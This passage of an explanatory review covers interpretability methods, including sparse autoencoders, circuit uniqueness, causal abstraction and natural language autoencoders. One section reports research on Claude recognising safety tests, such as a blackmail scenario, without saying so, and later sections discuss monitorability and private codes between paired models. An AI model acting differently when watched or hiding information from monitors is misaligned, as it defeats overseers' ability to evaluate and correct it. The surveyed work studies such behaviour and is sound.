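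Kumar and Ahuja call the sparse autoencoder "not faithful" without setting a threshold for acceptable error. That verdict is harsher than it would be under Jacovi and Goldberg's graded standard. Kumar and Ahuja also allowed each method only five concepts per output. The larger limitation is that their measure works only for the last layer, where the outputs are a simple weighted sum of the concepts. In earlier layers, a simple formula could fail to reproduce the outputs even with the right concepts, because the rest of the network processes them in a more complicated way.

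## Whether faithfulness singles out one explanation

Even if researchers agreed on one test of faithfulness, several explanations of the same behaviour might pass it while using different concepts. If incompatible explanations regularly pass every test of faithfulness, faithfulness alone cannot determine which concepts an explanation should use.

Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if the available kind of data could, in principle, determine its value. Suppose a survey records each couple's total income but not what each partner earns. The total is identifiable, but the separate incomes are not, because every pair of incomes with the same sum would produce the same data. Those pairs form an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well. More data of the same kind will never shrink the class, but a new kind of data can, such as one partner's payslip.

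Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) applied this idea to interpretability in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*. They call two explanations incompatible if both cover the same behaviour and simplify the network in the same way, but involve different algorithms or place the same algorithm in different parts of the network. This definition excludes explanations that differ only in level of detail, since those can easily both be right.

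### Separating speech from music

Joshi and colleagues give the example of an autoencoder that finds two components in its data, which a researcher labels "speech" and "music". Another solution, equally good at reconstructing the data, could blend the two. A small calculation shows how. Suppose a clip with only speech has the activation (1, 0), a clip with only music has (0, 1), and a clip with both has (1, 1). If we turn the axes by 45 degrees, an activation (s, m) gets the new coordinates (s + m)/√2 and (s − m)/√2. The sparsity penalty adds up the sizes of the coordinates, ignoring minus signs:

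| Clip | Original coordinates | Penalty | Turned coordinates | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speech only | (1, 0) | 1 | (0.71, 0.71) | 1.41 |
| Music only | (0, 1) | 1 | (0.71, −0.71) | 1.41 |
| Both | (1, 1) | 2 | (1.41, 0) | 1.41 |

Both pairs of axes reconstruct every clip perfectly, because the decoder can turn the axes back. Reconstruction error therefore can't show whether the right concepts are "speech" and "music" or "total sound" and "speech minus music".

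The sparsity penalty does favor one set of axes over the other. The turned axes have a penalty of 1.41 per clip, whether the clip contains one source or both. The original axes have a penalty of 1 for a clip with one source and 2 for a clip with both. Training therefore keeps speech and music separate if they never occur together, and merges them into a single feature if they always do. When a share p of the clips contains both, the average penalty for the original axes is 1 + p, which is lower than 1.41 as long as p is below about 41%.

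The directions a sparse autoencoder learns don't depend on what the model does with the activations. Suppose the model uses speech to write a transcript and music to guess the genre. A sparse autoencoder trained only on clips that contain both would merge them, even though the model uses them separately on those clips. If the model instead used only the total amount of sound, a sparse autoencoder trained on clips with one source each would still separate speech from music. A larger dictionary could have one direction for speech, one for music and one for the combination, which would have a lower loss on mixed data than either pair of axes. But these directions would also reflect how often the sources occur together, not how the model uses them.

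### Every explanation of a tiny network

Nobody can list every possible explanation of a language model, so Méloux and colleagues studied networks small enough that they could list every explanation. In their main example, a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each computes "exclusive or" (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. One way to compute XOR is to check whether at least one input is 1 and whether both are, then answer 1 if the first is true and the second is false. Another is to check whether only the first input is 1 and whether only the second is, then answer 1 if either is true. The two methods always give the same answer but use different intermediate concepts.

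Méloux and colleagues searched for explanations using both strategies that researchers use on larger models. In the circuit-first search, they ran every possible part of the network on its own and kept the 85 parts, or circuits, that still computed XOR perfectly. They then looked for ways to read each neuron as a logical operation, and found about 536 consistent readings per circuit on average. In the algorithm-first search, they took the two methods above and used interchange interventions to find neurons that could hold their intermediate variables. They found 159 placements with perfect accuracy, including some for each method.

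As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. No network had just one circuit reading. Networks that had to compute several logical operations at once had fewer explanations, though the decline levelled off after four operations. This is mildly encouraging for research on language models, which perform many tasks with the same neurons, but nobody has shown that the trend extends to them. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

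However, these counts exaggerate the disagreement. For one circuit in another XOR network, Méloux and colleagues list all 24 readings, and many of them differ only in wording. Suppose one neuron stands for "the inputs are not both 1" and another for "neither input is 1". In one reading, a later neuron computes "the first or the second", and in another it repeats the first. These are equivalent, because whenever neither input is 1, the inputs are also not both 1. If we group the readings that match on every input, only six are left.

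The remaining six differ only in the threshold between high and low activation. Each first-layer neuron in this circuit is most active when neither input is 1, less active when one is, and least active when both are. The neuron therefore stands for "not both" if the threshold is low and "neither" if it is high. If three values were allowed, the neuron could be described as tracking how many inputs are 1, which would cover both readings. Part of the ambiguity therefore comes from requiring every neuron to stand for a yes-or-no concept.

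Interventions narrowed the choice further. Méloux and colleagues tested 56 ways of writing XOR on the same network, and only four passed. All four build on the same two facts, whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. The intervention test nearly determined which concepts explain this network, but not which neurons hold them. In the main example, it did not determine the concepts either, because two methods with different intermediate steps both passed.

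### Are circuits in language models unique?

In a demonstration by Goodfire, a language model answered "Scar" to a riddle about *The Lion King*. When the researchers removed a group of 18 neurons, the answer changed to "Simba", the intermediate step in solving the riddle. In *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, Yavuz (2026) asked how much of such a group is necessary. Yavuz used similar two-step questions in three small language models and selected 12 neurons for each question. Yavuz replaced these neurons' activations with the values they take when the model is given only the first step, such as "Who is the main character of The Lion King?", and repeated this for all 4,096 subsets of the 12 neurons.

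Changing all 12 neurons made the model prefer the intermediate answer on 28 of 32 questions. On 17 of those 28, changing either of two groups with no neurons in common was enough. This was more common when the model's preference for its original answer was weak (13 of 15 questions) than when it was strong (4 of 13). Yavuz chose the cutoff between weak and strong after seeing some of the results, so the exact split deserves little weight.

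The separate groups of neurons may be parts of one mechanism spread over many neurons, so they don't show that these models contain several rival mechanisms. Yavuz found that the neurons' effects roughly add up, and simple addition would produce the same pattern. Suppose each of the 12 neurons lowers the model's preference for the right answer by 1 point. If the preference is 3.5 points, any four neurons can reverse it, so the 12 contain three separate groups of four. If it is 6.5 points, seven neurons are needed, and any two groups of seven must overlap. Whether or not the groups form one mechanism, it would be wrong to call one group of four *the* neurons responsible if another four would have the same effect.

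Other studies find that the circuit depends on how researchers look for it. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026) varied seven defensible analysis choices and got different circuits. These circuits were not functionally interchangeable in a direct test, which suggests that they were not the same mechanism in different forms. The size of the units also matters. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* found that circuits made of whole components, such as MLP blocks, are consistent for a given task but overlap heavily with the circuits for unrelated tasks. Circuits made of individual neurons are specific to a task but inconsistent. Preliminary results suggest that circuits made of learned features are neither consistent nor specific.

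### Alignment maps that do the computing

In an interchange intervention, the alignment map may first convert a layer's activations into new coordinates. The researcher then swaps some of these coordinates between two inputs and uses the inverse map to convert the result back into activations. If the map is linear, choosing which coordinates to swap amounts to choosing directions in activation space. But the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require linear maps, and *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (Sutter, Minder and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens when the maps can be nonlinear.

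They proved that some map will then perfectly match any network that solves a task with any algorithm for the same task. The proof needs four further assumptions:

- it is possible to number all the inputs one by one
- no two inputs produce the same activations at any layer
- at every layer, some activations lead to each possible output
- the network has room for the algorithm's variables in the right order

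Sutter and colleagues argue that real networks come close to meeting these conditions.

The lookup table for adding three numbers shows how such a match is possible. The table never computes X + Y, but suppose the map does this addition when it converts each entry into the coordinates (X, X + Y, Z). The entry for 1 + 2 + 3 becomes (1, 3, 3). To test the hypothesis, the researcher replaces the middle coordinate with its value for 4 + 7 + 6, which is 11. This gives (1, 11, 3), which the inverse map converts into the entry for 1 + 10 + 3. The table returns 14, as the hypothesis predicts.

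Sutter and colleagues showed that maps can learn to do this in practice. They trained a small network to take two pairs of objects and answer "true" if the objects match within both pairs or within neither, and "false" otherwise. With linear maps, accuracy for the intermediate variables fell sharply in the third layer, which suggested that the network used them earlier. With a flexible non-linear map, accuracy was nearly perfect in every layer, so the test no longer showed where the network used them. The same kind of map reached over 80% on an untrained network, where guessing would give about 50%.

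The results for language models were more extreme. The task was indirect object identification, and the hypothesis was that the model first computes the order in which the names appear. A non-linear map reached 100% accuracy on untrained models of every size, though an untrained model cannot do the task. The theorem assumes a network that solves the task, so it doesn't cover this case. The experiment therefore suggests that the problem is wider than the proof shows.

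### Restricting the maps

The obvious response is to allow only linear maps, which worked fairly well in the experiments by Sutter and colleagues. As one of the language models learned the task, the linear map's accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's own performance, and it came close to 100% only once the model was fully trained. But a researcher who allows only linear maps assumes that the model represents concepts as directions or linear subspaces, so the test can't provide independent evidence for that assumption. Sutter and colleagues cite strong evidence that some networks encode some concepts non-linearly, and they recommend deciding case by case which maps to allow.

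Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) defend causal abstraction differently in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*. They compare the theorem to an old problem in the philosophy of mind. Hilary Putnam and John Searle argued that if implementing a program only requires some mapping between physical states and the program's states, then almost any object implements almost any program. Geiger and colleagues accept a permissive definition of implementation, under which a network may implement many algorithms, but they deny that every implementation explains what the network does.

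In their view, a good explanation should carry over to new cases. Suppose a child can tell whether two shapes match and whether two faces match, and can say whether the two answers are the same. If the child really compares the answers, they should be able to do the same with pairs of arrows without further teaching. A map tailored to shapes and faces would give no reason to expect this. Sutter and colleagues found such a failure. Their non-linear map worked on new test sentences, but its accuracy was low when those sentences contained names that had not appeared in training.

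Generalisation is a good reason to reject maps that do the computing themselves, and it doesn't require assuming that all concepts are linear. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained language model shown to have a non-linear causal variable, but they expect the right restriction to differ between systems and tasks. However, generalisation can't resolve the XOR example, because XOR has only four possible inputs and every surviving explanation already gets all of them right. Geiger and colleagues concede that for one narrowly defined behaviour of one network, it is hard to ask for more than their permissive definition provides. Their solution also adds a second standard to faithfulness, since it selects among faithful explanations by how well they predict new cases.

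### Comparing explanations with random networks

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis found places in its brain where activity predicted the emotions in the pictures. The analysis made so many comparisons, without correcting for their number, that some were bound to succeed by chance. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has a similar problem, because many of its methods produce plausible explanations of random networks. It proposes treating each explanation as a statistical estimate and testing it against a null model, a comparison system that lacks the mechanism the explanation describes.

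The simplest null model is the same network with random weights. Researchers apply their method to the real network and to B random ones, and score each explanation in the same way. They then calculate:

p = (1 + number of random networks that score at least as high as the real one) / (B + 1)

A small p means that random networks rarely do as well. With 100 random networks, the smallest possible p is 1/101, or about 0.01. If every random network scores 100% with non-linear maps, p is 1, so a score of 100% on a trained model is no evidence for the hypothesis.

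The paper applied the test to linear probes for sentiment in BERT, an older language model from Google. Probes at every layer did much better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on 100 random versions of the model. Probes can succeed on random versions because words such as "awful" reveal the sentiment of a film review, and some of that information survives a pass through random layers. A probe's success was therefore weak evidence that BERT had computed anything about sentiment, though the result doesn't show that BERT lacks information about it. Probes for parts of speech beat those on the random networks only at the middle layers.

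The result also depends on the choice of null model. In another of Yavuz's experiments, setting 12 chosen neurons to zero reduced a model's preference for the right answer by 27% on questions about capital cities. Zeroing 12 random neurons made almost no difference, so the chosen neurons looked important for recalling capitals. But replacing their activations with those from questions about other capitals also made almost no difference. The neurons were about equally active on every question, so the model depended on them, but they apparently carried no information about any particular capital. A network with random weights can also be a misleading null model, because it may have the mechanism by luck. Méloux and colleagues found several explanations for random networks that happened to compute a logical operation, and some of those explanations may well be accurate.

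Null models can rule out explanations that fit anything, but they cannot decide between two explanations that both do better than chance. *Dead Salmons* illustrates this with a model in which two internal nodes, A and B, each copy the input, and the output is 1 if either node is 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the output perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both nodes, but it cannot decide between A and B because the model is symmetric in them.

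A different intervention distinguishes the explanations. If the input is 0 and a researcher sets A to 1, the output becomes 1, but the explanation that includes only B predicts 0. Setting B to 1 refutes the explanation that includes only A in the same way, which leaves only the circuit with both nodes. Further interventions can therefore remove an ambiguity, but in this example the researchers knew which nodes to change. In a large network, one pathway might take over from another only on certain inputs, and finding the interventions that distinguish them is an unsolved problem.

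### Varying the data

More varied data can also shrink an equivalence class. In the speech and music example, adding enough clips with only one source favors the original axes. Joshi and colleagues describe the sparse shift autoencoder, which learns from pairs of texts that differ in some unknown set of concepts. If the concepts vary enough across the pairs, the method is mathematically guaranteed to recover each of them, though their order and scale remain arbitrary. It can't separate sentiment from topic, for example, if the two always change together.

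The guarantee is useful because it specifies what a researcher has to check. To study sentiment apart from topic, for example, a researcher can write positive and negative texts on the same subject. This is harder for a concept nobody has thought of, because nobody knows what to vary. Separating two factors in the data also doesn't show that the model uses them separately. A model may respond only to the total amount of sound even when the data separates speech from music, so the researcher still has to intervene on each of them.

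### How much uniqueness does a task need?

Joshi and colleagues suggest that researchers should demand only as much uniqueness as their task requires:

| Task | What the evidence must settle | What may stay ambiguous |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no classification | The space that contains the concepts | Any invertible linear mixing of the coordinates, with a shift |
| Steering | Which group of coordinates belongs to each concept | Mixing within a group |
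| Editing a piece of knowledge | Which single coordinate belongs to each concept | Order and scale |

Either pair of axes works for detecting speech, for example, because a linear classifier can recover the original coordinates from the turned ones. Someone who wants to make speech louder without affecting music needs separate coordinates for the two. If speech itself takes up several coordinates, such as pitch and volume, it may not matter how these are mixed, unless someone wants to change the pitch alone, which requires a separate coordinate for pitch.

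This sensibly avoids asking for too much, and it might explain why steering sometimes works where editing fails. But the table is a proposal, and Joshi and colleagues list the weakest requirement that suffices for steering or editing in practice as an open question. Researchers also can't easily know whether an ambiguity will stay harmless. For example, the full-stop detector that could pass for a detector of AI writing would fail if someone changed the punctuation. A researcher who plans to use a detector on unfamiliar inputs, as safety monitoring requires, therefore needs evidence that rules out more alternatives than the original data can.

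### Could several explanations be true?

There may be no need to choose a single explanation. Méloux and colleagues point out that classical mechanics has two formulations, the Lagrangian and the Hamiltonian, which posit different underlying entities but make the same predictions. Explanations of a network could coexist in a similar way. Anyone with the weights can run the network, so its full computation is already known, and an explanation is a summary of that computation. Two summaries can use different concepts and both be accurate. For example, "not both" and "neither" can each describe a neuron that tracks how many inputs are 1.

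Sometimes there are several explanations because the model performs a task in more than one way. It may contain two pathways that can each perform the task, in which case the right explanation includes both. It may also handle different examples of the task differently. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* therefore groups examples before looking for circuits, without using labels for the kind of example, and treats each group as a hypothesis about a separate mechanism. If the hypothesis is correct, two circuits that seemed to be competing explanations describe different inputs.

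This reply is less convincing when the explanations predict different results for an intervention, as the circuits for A alone and B alone did. At most one of these predictions can be right, and researchers can usually find out which by running the experiment. *Dead Salmons* makes the related point that someone who believes a network implements one true algorithm still needs evidence that singles out that algorithm.

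If several explanations are true, someone who has to pick one needs a reason other than faithfulness, as the original argument concluded. But faithfulness still rules out many explanations. Interventions eliminated 52 of the 56 ways of writing XOR in one network, and comparisons with random networks expose maps that would fit anything. *Dead Salmons* recommends reporting the whole equivalence class instead of one arbitrary member. Nobody could read a list of 45,000 circuit readings, but a researcher could report what the surviving explanations have in common. For example, the four remaining XOR formulas all rely on whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is.

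## Whether descriptions in words are true

The explanations of the XOR network were formulas, so Méloux and colleagues could work out what each one predicted for an intervention and test it. A description in English is easier to read but harder to test. A description that changes whenever the model's internal state changes is connected to that state, but it can still contain false statements about what the state is or does, so the relevant standard is truthfulness.

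### Labels for something correlated

The problem affects even the short labels that language models give to neurons and learned features. Researchers score a label by how well it predicts the unit's activity. This score can't distinguish a label for what the unit responds to from a label for something that usually occurs alongside it, a weakness that Bills and colleagues acknowledged in their GPT-2 project and that Šekrst and Geld also point out.

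A wrong label can score well, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a feature is active on contracts, and a test set of 100 passages includes 20 contracts. The word "shall" appears in 18 of the contracts and in two passages from the Bible. The label "contains the word 'shall'" is then right about 96 of the 100 passages, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.88 with the feature's activity, well above the GPT-2 project's threshold of 0.7. On a second test set, with 20 contracts in plain English that avoid "shall", 20 passages from the Bible that contain it, and 60 other texts, the correlation drops to −0.25.

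More varied test sets would reveal the flaw in this label, as translating "living room" into French did for another. But even a label that predicted a feature's activity perfectly could be wrong about what the model uses the feature for.

### How a natural language autoencoder works

A natural language autoencoder describes the whole activation at one token of one text, whereas an automatic label describes one unit across many texts. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (2026). It uses two language models, both adapted from the model under study.

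The verbalizer turns an activation into text. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, with the activation inserted where a word's embedding would go, and writes four or five short snippets. The reconstructor turns the text back into an activation. It is a copy of the original model, cut off after the layer the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map with a shift converts its last activation into an estimate ĥ of the original activation h.

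Training requires no correct descriptions, because each description earns a reward that depends only on the estimate:

reward = −‖h − ĥ‖²

Reinforcement learning makes the verbalizer more likely to write descriptions that earn a high reward, and ordinary regression trains the reconstructor to recover the activations from those descriptions.

This reward does not favour readable English. When the team started from exact copies of the original model, the verbalizer wrote nonsense because it had never been given a middle-layer activation in place of a word. The team therefore first trained both models on summaries by Claude Opus 4.5, which read text snippets cut off at a random point and described what a language model would be "thinking about" there. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the summaries.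 Claude never saw the activations, so its summaries were educated guesses.

A penalty then keeps the text readable during the main training. Šekrst and Geld explain that it measures how far the verbalizer's next-token probabilities have moved from what they were after the warm start. The verbalizer would therefore lose some reward if it drifted into a code that only the reconstructor could read.

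The usual summary of performance is the fraction of variance explained:

1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the average activation, so always guessing the average scores 0 and perfect reconstruction scores 1. If guessing the average gave an error of 0.5 and the reconstructions gave an error of 0.15, the score would be 0.7. The warm start alone typically scored 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders for three Claude models reached 0.6 to 0.8.

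### What the descriptions revealed about Claude

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues first tried the method on a line of verse, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which Claude Opus 4.6 followed with a line ending in "rabbit". The description of the activation at the line break already mentioned a rabbit. The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and added the difference between the outputs to Claude's activation. The rhyme changed to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, so the description was connected to something Claude used to choose its rhyme. But the descriptions for this prompt also referred to an earlier line that did not exist, "Here is a verse that's short and sweet".

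The method's most important use so far is in studying evaluation awareness, where a model recognises that it is being tested and may behave differently as a result. One safety test checks whether Claude will resort to blackmail after learning that an engineer who plans to replace it is having an affair. Claude Opus 4.6 declined to blackmail the engineer and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations contained the phrase "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

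To measure this, the team described the activations at 50 random tokens of each response and flagged the response if any description referred to a test. They flagged two of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. They flagged more than 5% of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those Claude never mentioned a test in its output. The rate rose when the team steered Claude's activations towards "this is a test" and fell when they steered away from it. Making the prompts more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all 11 evaluations where the team tried this.

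Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against treating these rates as a measure of how strongly Claude suspects a test. The rule of flagging a response when just one of its 50 descriptions refers to a test was arbitrary, and the rates depend heavily on it. If each description had an independent 1% chance of wrongly referring to a test, the rule would flag about 40% of responses. The method can also undercount. On the blackmail test, it flagged fewer responses than the number in which Claude openly mentioned a test.

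### Identifying a state without describing it

Šekrst and Geld accept most of these findings but argue that the reconstruction score is no evidence that the descriptions are true. Their argument has five steps:

1. A description can identify an activation, meaning pick it out from others, and it can also describe what the activation does in the model.
2. The reward depends only on how close the reconstructed activation is to the original.
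3. To get close, a text only has to identify the activation.
4. A text can identify an activation and be silent or wrong about what it does.
5. A good reconstruction is therefore no evidence that the account of what the activation does is true.

A description might say that a state is active on words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and that it is the model's decision to soften bad news. The reconstructor, which rebuilds the state from the description, may need only the list of words. If so, deleting the clause about softening bad news would leave the reconstruction score unchanged. Replacing it with a false clause, such as one saying that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would change the score only to the extent that the new words changed the reconstruction. Intervening on the state could distinguish these versions, because they predict different changes in the model's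 behaviour.

A true description can also identify something without explaining anything. In the Dallas example, "the Lone Star State" and "the state where Dallas is" both refer to Texas, but only the second helps a reader understand how the model gets from Dallas to Austin.

The second premise is the definition of the reward, so anyone who objects has to dispute the third or fourth. The reconstructor reads the whole text, and false clauses might tend to make its estimate less accurate. If so, training would indirectly favour true descriptions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found some support for this when they deleted individual claims from descriptions. Deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false claims about a related subject worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The trends were noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that they would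 expect the same results if the score rewarded closeness to the subject, and that all the deleted claims were about the text Claude was reading, not about what its activations do.

Their argument shows that a description of what activations do needs a separate test of whether it is true, not that such descriptions are usually false. For evaluation awareness, Šekrst and Geld doubt that the existing tests are enough, because a state that tracked artificial prompts or benchmark formatting would rise and fall under the same manipulations. This objection is less convincing for the steering experiment. Its direction came from comparing a prompt that told Claude it was being tested with a matched prompt that did not, so formatting probably doesn't explain the result. But the state might represent the topic of testing rather than a belief that this conversation is a test, and the experiment cannot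 distinguish the two.

Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), was less careful than the paper, describing the method in its subtitle as "Turning Claude's thoughts into text". Šekrst and Geld worry that a regulator who takes the subtitle literally will treat a description as testimony, or the lack of an incriminating description as proof of innocence.

### Perfect retrieval, poor answers

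Working independently, Chalnev (2026) had already shown in *Cycle-Consistent Activation Oracles* that a description can reliably identify an activation without describing it accurately. Chalnev trained a similar pair of models on the open model Qwen3-8B. The test was to generate descriptions of 1,000 activations, reconstruct an activation from each description, and find its closest match among the original 1,000. The closest match was the correct activation 95.7% of the time.

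This sounds more impressive than it is, because the answers to ten yes-or-no questions are in principle enough to tell 1,000 things apart. A description can leave out or get wrong a great deal and still be the best match. When another language model used the descriptions to answer simple questions about the text, it did worse than a linear probe on the original activation every time:

| Question about the text | Probe on the activation | Answer from the description |
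|---|---|---|
| Is the sentiment positive? | 88.5% | 72.5% |
| Is the person in this biography male or female? | 81.0% | 61.3% |
| Is this news item about sport? | 94.2% | 91.5% |
| Is it in the past tense? | 97.5% | 94.5% |
| Is it singular or plural? | 96.2% | 88.5% |
| Which language is it in? (after multilingual training) | 99.5% | 78.5% |

The probes had an advantage, since Chalnev trained each one for its question, while the verbalizer produced its descriptions without access to the questions. Still, the gap shows that the activations contained information that was missing from the text. The examples suggest that the verbalizer replaced this information with made-up details. For a word problem where Alice gives apples to Bob, it kept the structure of the situation but described Sarah giving away marbles.

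Chalnev points out that even a correct description may contain the verbalizer's own conclusions. The verbalizer is a capable language model, so it may guess the original text from the activation and reason from there. If a description of an activation from the middle of a calculation contains the answer, a reader can't tell whether the original model had already computed it or the verbalizer worked it out.

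### Checking descriptions claim by claim

A score for a whole description can hide false statements, so several teams have split descriptions into single claims and compared each one with the text the model was reading. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about the text's theme were more often right than claims about names or quotations. For example, when the text was about Korean historical records, one description named a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true.

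*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) applied the check to the four autoencoders that Anthropic released for open models. An automated judge rated between 76% and 93% of the claims in the descriptions as unsupported or contradicted by the source text. Yet a language model given the same descriptions could pick the true continuation of the text out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

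One of their examples suggests how both can be true. A text gave the real name of the singer Jonn Hart as Di'Jonn Grizzell, but the description gave the names Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but each contains "ell", as "Grizzell" does, and a reconstructor could plausibly use that resemblance. A false claim can carry real information about an activation, so a reward for reconstruction does not remove it.

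The figures of 76–93% probably overstate how many claims are wrong about the activation. The judge counted a claim as unsupported if it did not follow from the source text, but the warm start had trained the verbalizers to describe what might come next. A claim that the model predicts a list of dates could be correct about the activation even if the text so far contains no dates. The check can therefore establish whether claims about the text are true, but it gives only weak evidence about claims about the model.

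Lek and colleagues also trained three autoencoders themselves and found that unsupported claims became more common as reconstruction improved. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had found that the rate of false claims stayed roughly constant during training. The two teams used different models and judges, and Lek and colleagues counted unsupported claims as well as contradicted ones, so the results don't necessarily conflict. If better reconstruction required truer descriptions, such claims should have become less common, but neither team found that.

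### Changing one claim at a time

A second kind of check alters a claim and measures whether the reconstruction gets worse. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, Dingeto (2026) replaced 1,517 specific claims from the released autoencoder for Qwen2.5-7B with false alternatives. The reconstruction depended on only about 2% of the claims. The test misses a lot, and in a control it detected a topic known to be in the activation just 28% of the time. But even if it detected specific claims at that same rate, the true figure would be only about 7%. The activations seem to contain few of these details, because probes recovered specific facts from them about a third as well as the general subject. The warm start may have added to the unsupported claims, because Claude's summaries were full of exact names and quotations, and the verbalizer learned to write in that style whether or not the activation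 contained such details.

Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, compared complete descriptions instead, testing which of two gave a reconstruction closer to the true activation. The original description gave the closer reconstruction in all 320 comparisons with descriptions of other activations, but in only 60.2% of comparisons with versions of itself that had one claim changed. This second result comes from 35 conversations, and its 95% confidence interval, 47% to 73%, includes the 50% expected from guessing.

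In one conversation, the altered description replaced "trademark" with "copyright" and kept every other word. Such edits increased the reconstruction error, measured as an angle between activations, by an average of 0.06 degrees. Lightly rewording a description without changing its meaning increased the error by 1.78 degrees, so a reworded true description scored worse than a false one that kept most of the original words.

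However, the experiment assumes that the original description was true. Lek and colleagues judged 93% of the claims from the released autoencoder for this Qwen model to be unsupported or contradicted. If many of the claims that Denamganaï altered were already false, altering them replaced one false claim with another, so there was no reason to expect the original to do better. The 60.2% may therefore understate how well the reconstructor distinguishes true claims from false ones. A fairer test would alter only claims that a judge had first confirmed against the text.

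Both researchers also looked for private codes, which are wordings that the reconstructor relies on even though they are false when read normally. Dingeto found them in all five standard training runs on artificial texts in which every fact was known. The coded words had little effect on a reconstructor from a separate training run, which confirmed that they worked only between the pair trained together. The released autoencoders show little sign of this so far. Denamganaï had an outside model rewrite the descriptions, and the typical rewrite moved the reconstruction only 2.1% of the way to a description of a different activation. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French also did little damage. The false claims in these systems therefore seem to be fabrications in normal English rather than a private code.

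### Training for fewer false claims

Lek and colleagues trace part of the problem to the reward, which can fail to credit true and useful information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point north, south, east or west, and a description correctly narrows this down to "east or west". The reconstructor has to choose one direction. If it guesses east, the squared error is 0 if the activation points east and 4 if it points west, so the average is 2. The average error is also 2 with no description, so the verbalizer gets no extra reward for a true but partial one.

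Their alternative gives the reconstructor a noisy copy of the activation along with the text, and rewards text that helps to remove the noise. If the noisy copy could have come from east or north, "east or west" settles the matter. This change reduced the share of unsupported or contradicted claims on all three models they tested, and the descriptions stayed about as informative:

| Model | Standard training | New reward |
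|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% |

Most claims still failed the check. A more direct approach is to reward truth. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (November 2026) had a language model compare claims with the source text during the last 50 steps of training and adjust the reward accordingly. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. When they applied the same supervision throughout training, though, the verbalizer learned to write vague and hedged descriptions. "The model is processing text" is true of every activation but useless as a description, so the share of true claims means little without a measure of how much the claims convey. This supervision also applies only to claims that a judge can compare with a text.

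### Asking questions about an activation

Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations. Unlike a natural language autoencoder, an oracle learns from examples with known answers. In Anthropic's *Activation Oracles*, an oracle identified a secret word that another model had learned to hint at but never state.

Asking a question about an activation makes the output easier to use, but the question also suggests an answer. *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks* reports that the released oracles for Qwen3 often gave answers too vague to be wrong, and gave confident but invented details when pressed for specifics. Many of their successes came from guessing the text near the activation and paraphrasing it. *Building Better Activation Oracles* describes new training data meant to prevent this, which modestly improved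 the results.

Oracles also answer without giving a confidence level. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (Torrielli and Schneider-Kamp, 2026) compared five ways of estimating confidence on the secret-word task. Having the oracle score each word on a list of candidates gave the highest accuracy and best separated right answers from wrong ones. This method only works if the auditor can list the possible answers beforehand, which is hard for a hidden motive that nobody has thought of.

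Fraser-Taliente and colleagues give more weight to descriptions that nobody prompted. Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English messages in Russian, and the descriptions referred to Russian well before the reply began. If the team had instead asked an oracle whether the model thought the user was Russian, a "yes" could have been a guess based on the question.

### Auditing with unreliable descriptions

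The inventors of the method recommend reading descriptions for recurring themes, treating these as hypotheses and confirming them by other means. In the Russian case, the descriptions led them to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated a foreign prompt into English but left the response in the original language. In another case, a rigged calculator returned 492, but Claude ignored it and reported the correct answer, 491. The descriptions suggested that Claude had worked out the answer in advance, and an attribution graph supported this.

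There is also good evidence that the descriptions follow the content of the activations. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested this with analogies such as "man is to king as woman is to queen". For this example, they added the activations for "king" and "woman", subtracted the one for "man", and gave the result to the verbalizer. Across thousands of analogies and four models, the descriptions named the expected fourth word 80–87% of the time and almost never named the subtracted word. A verbalizer that only wrote plausible text about the three words would not treat the subtracted word differently from the others, so this is strong evidence of what Šekrst and Geld call identification.

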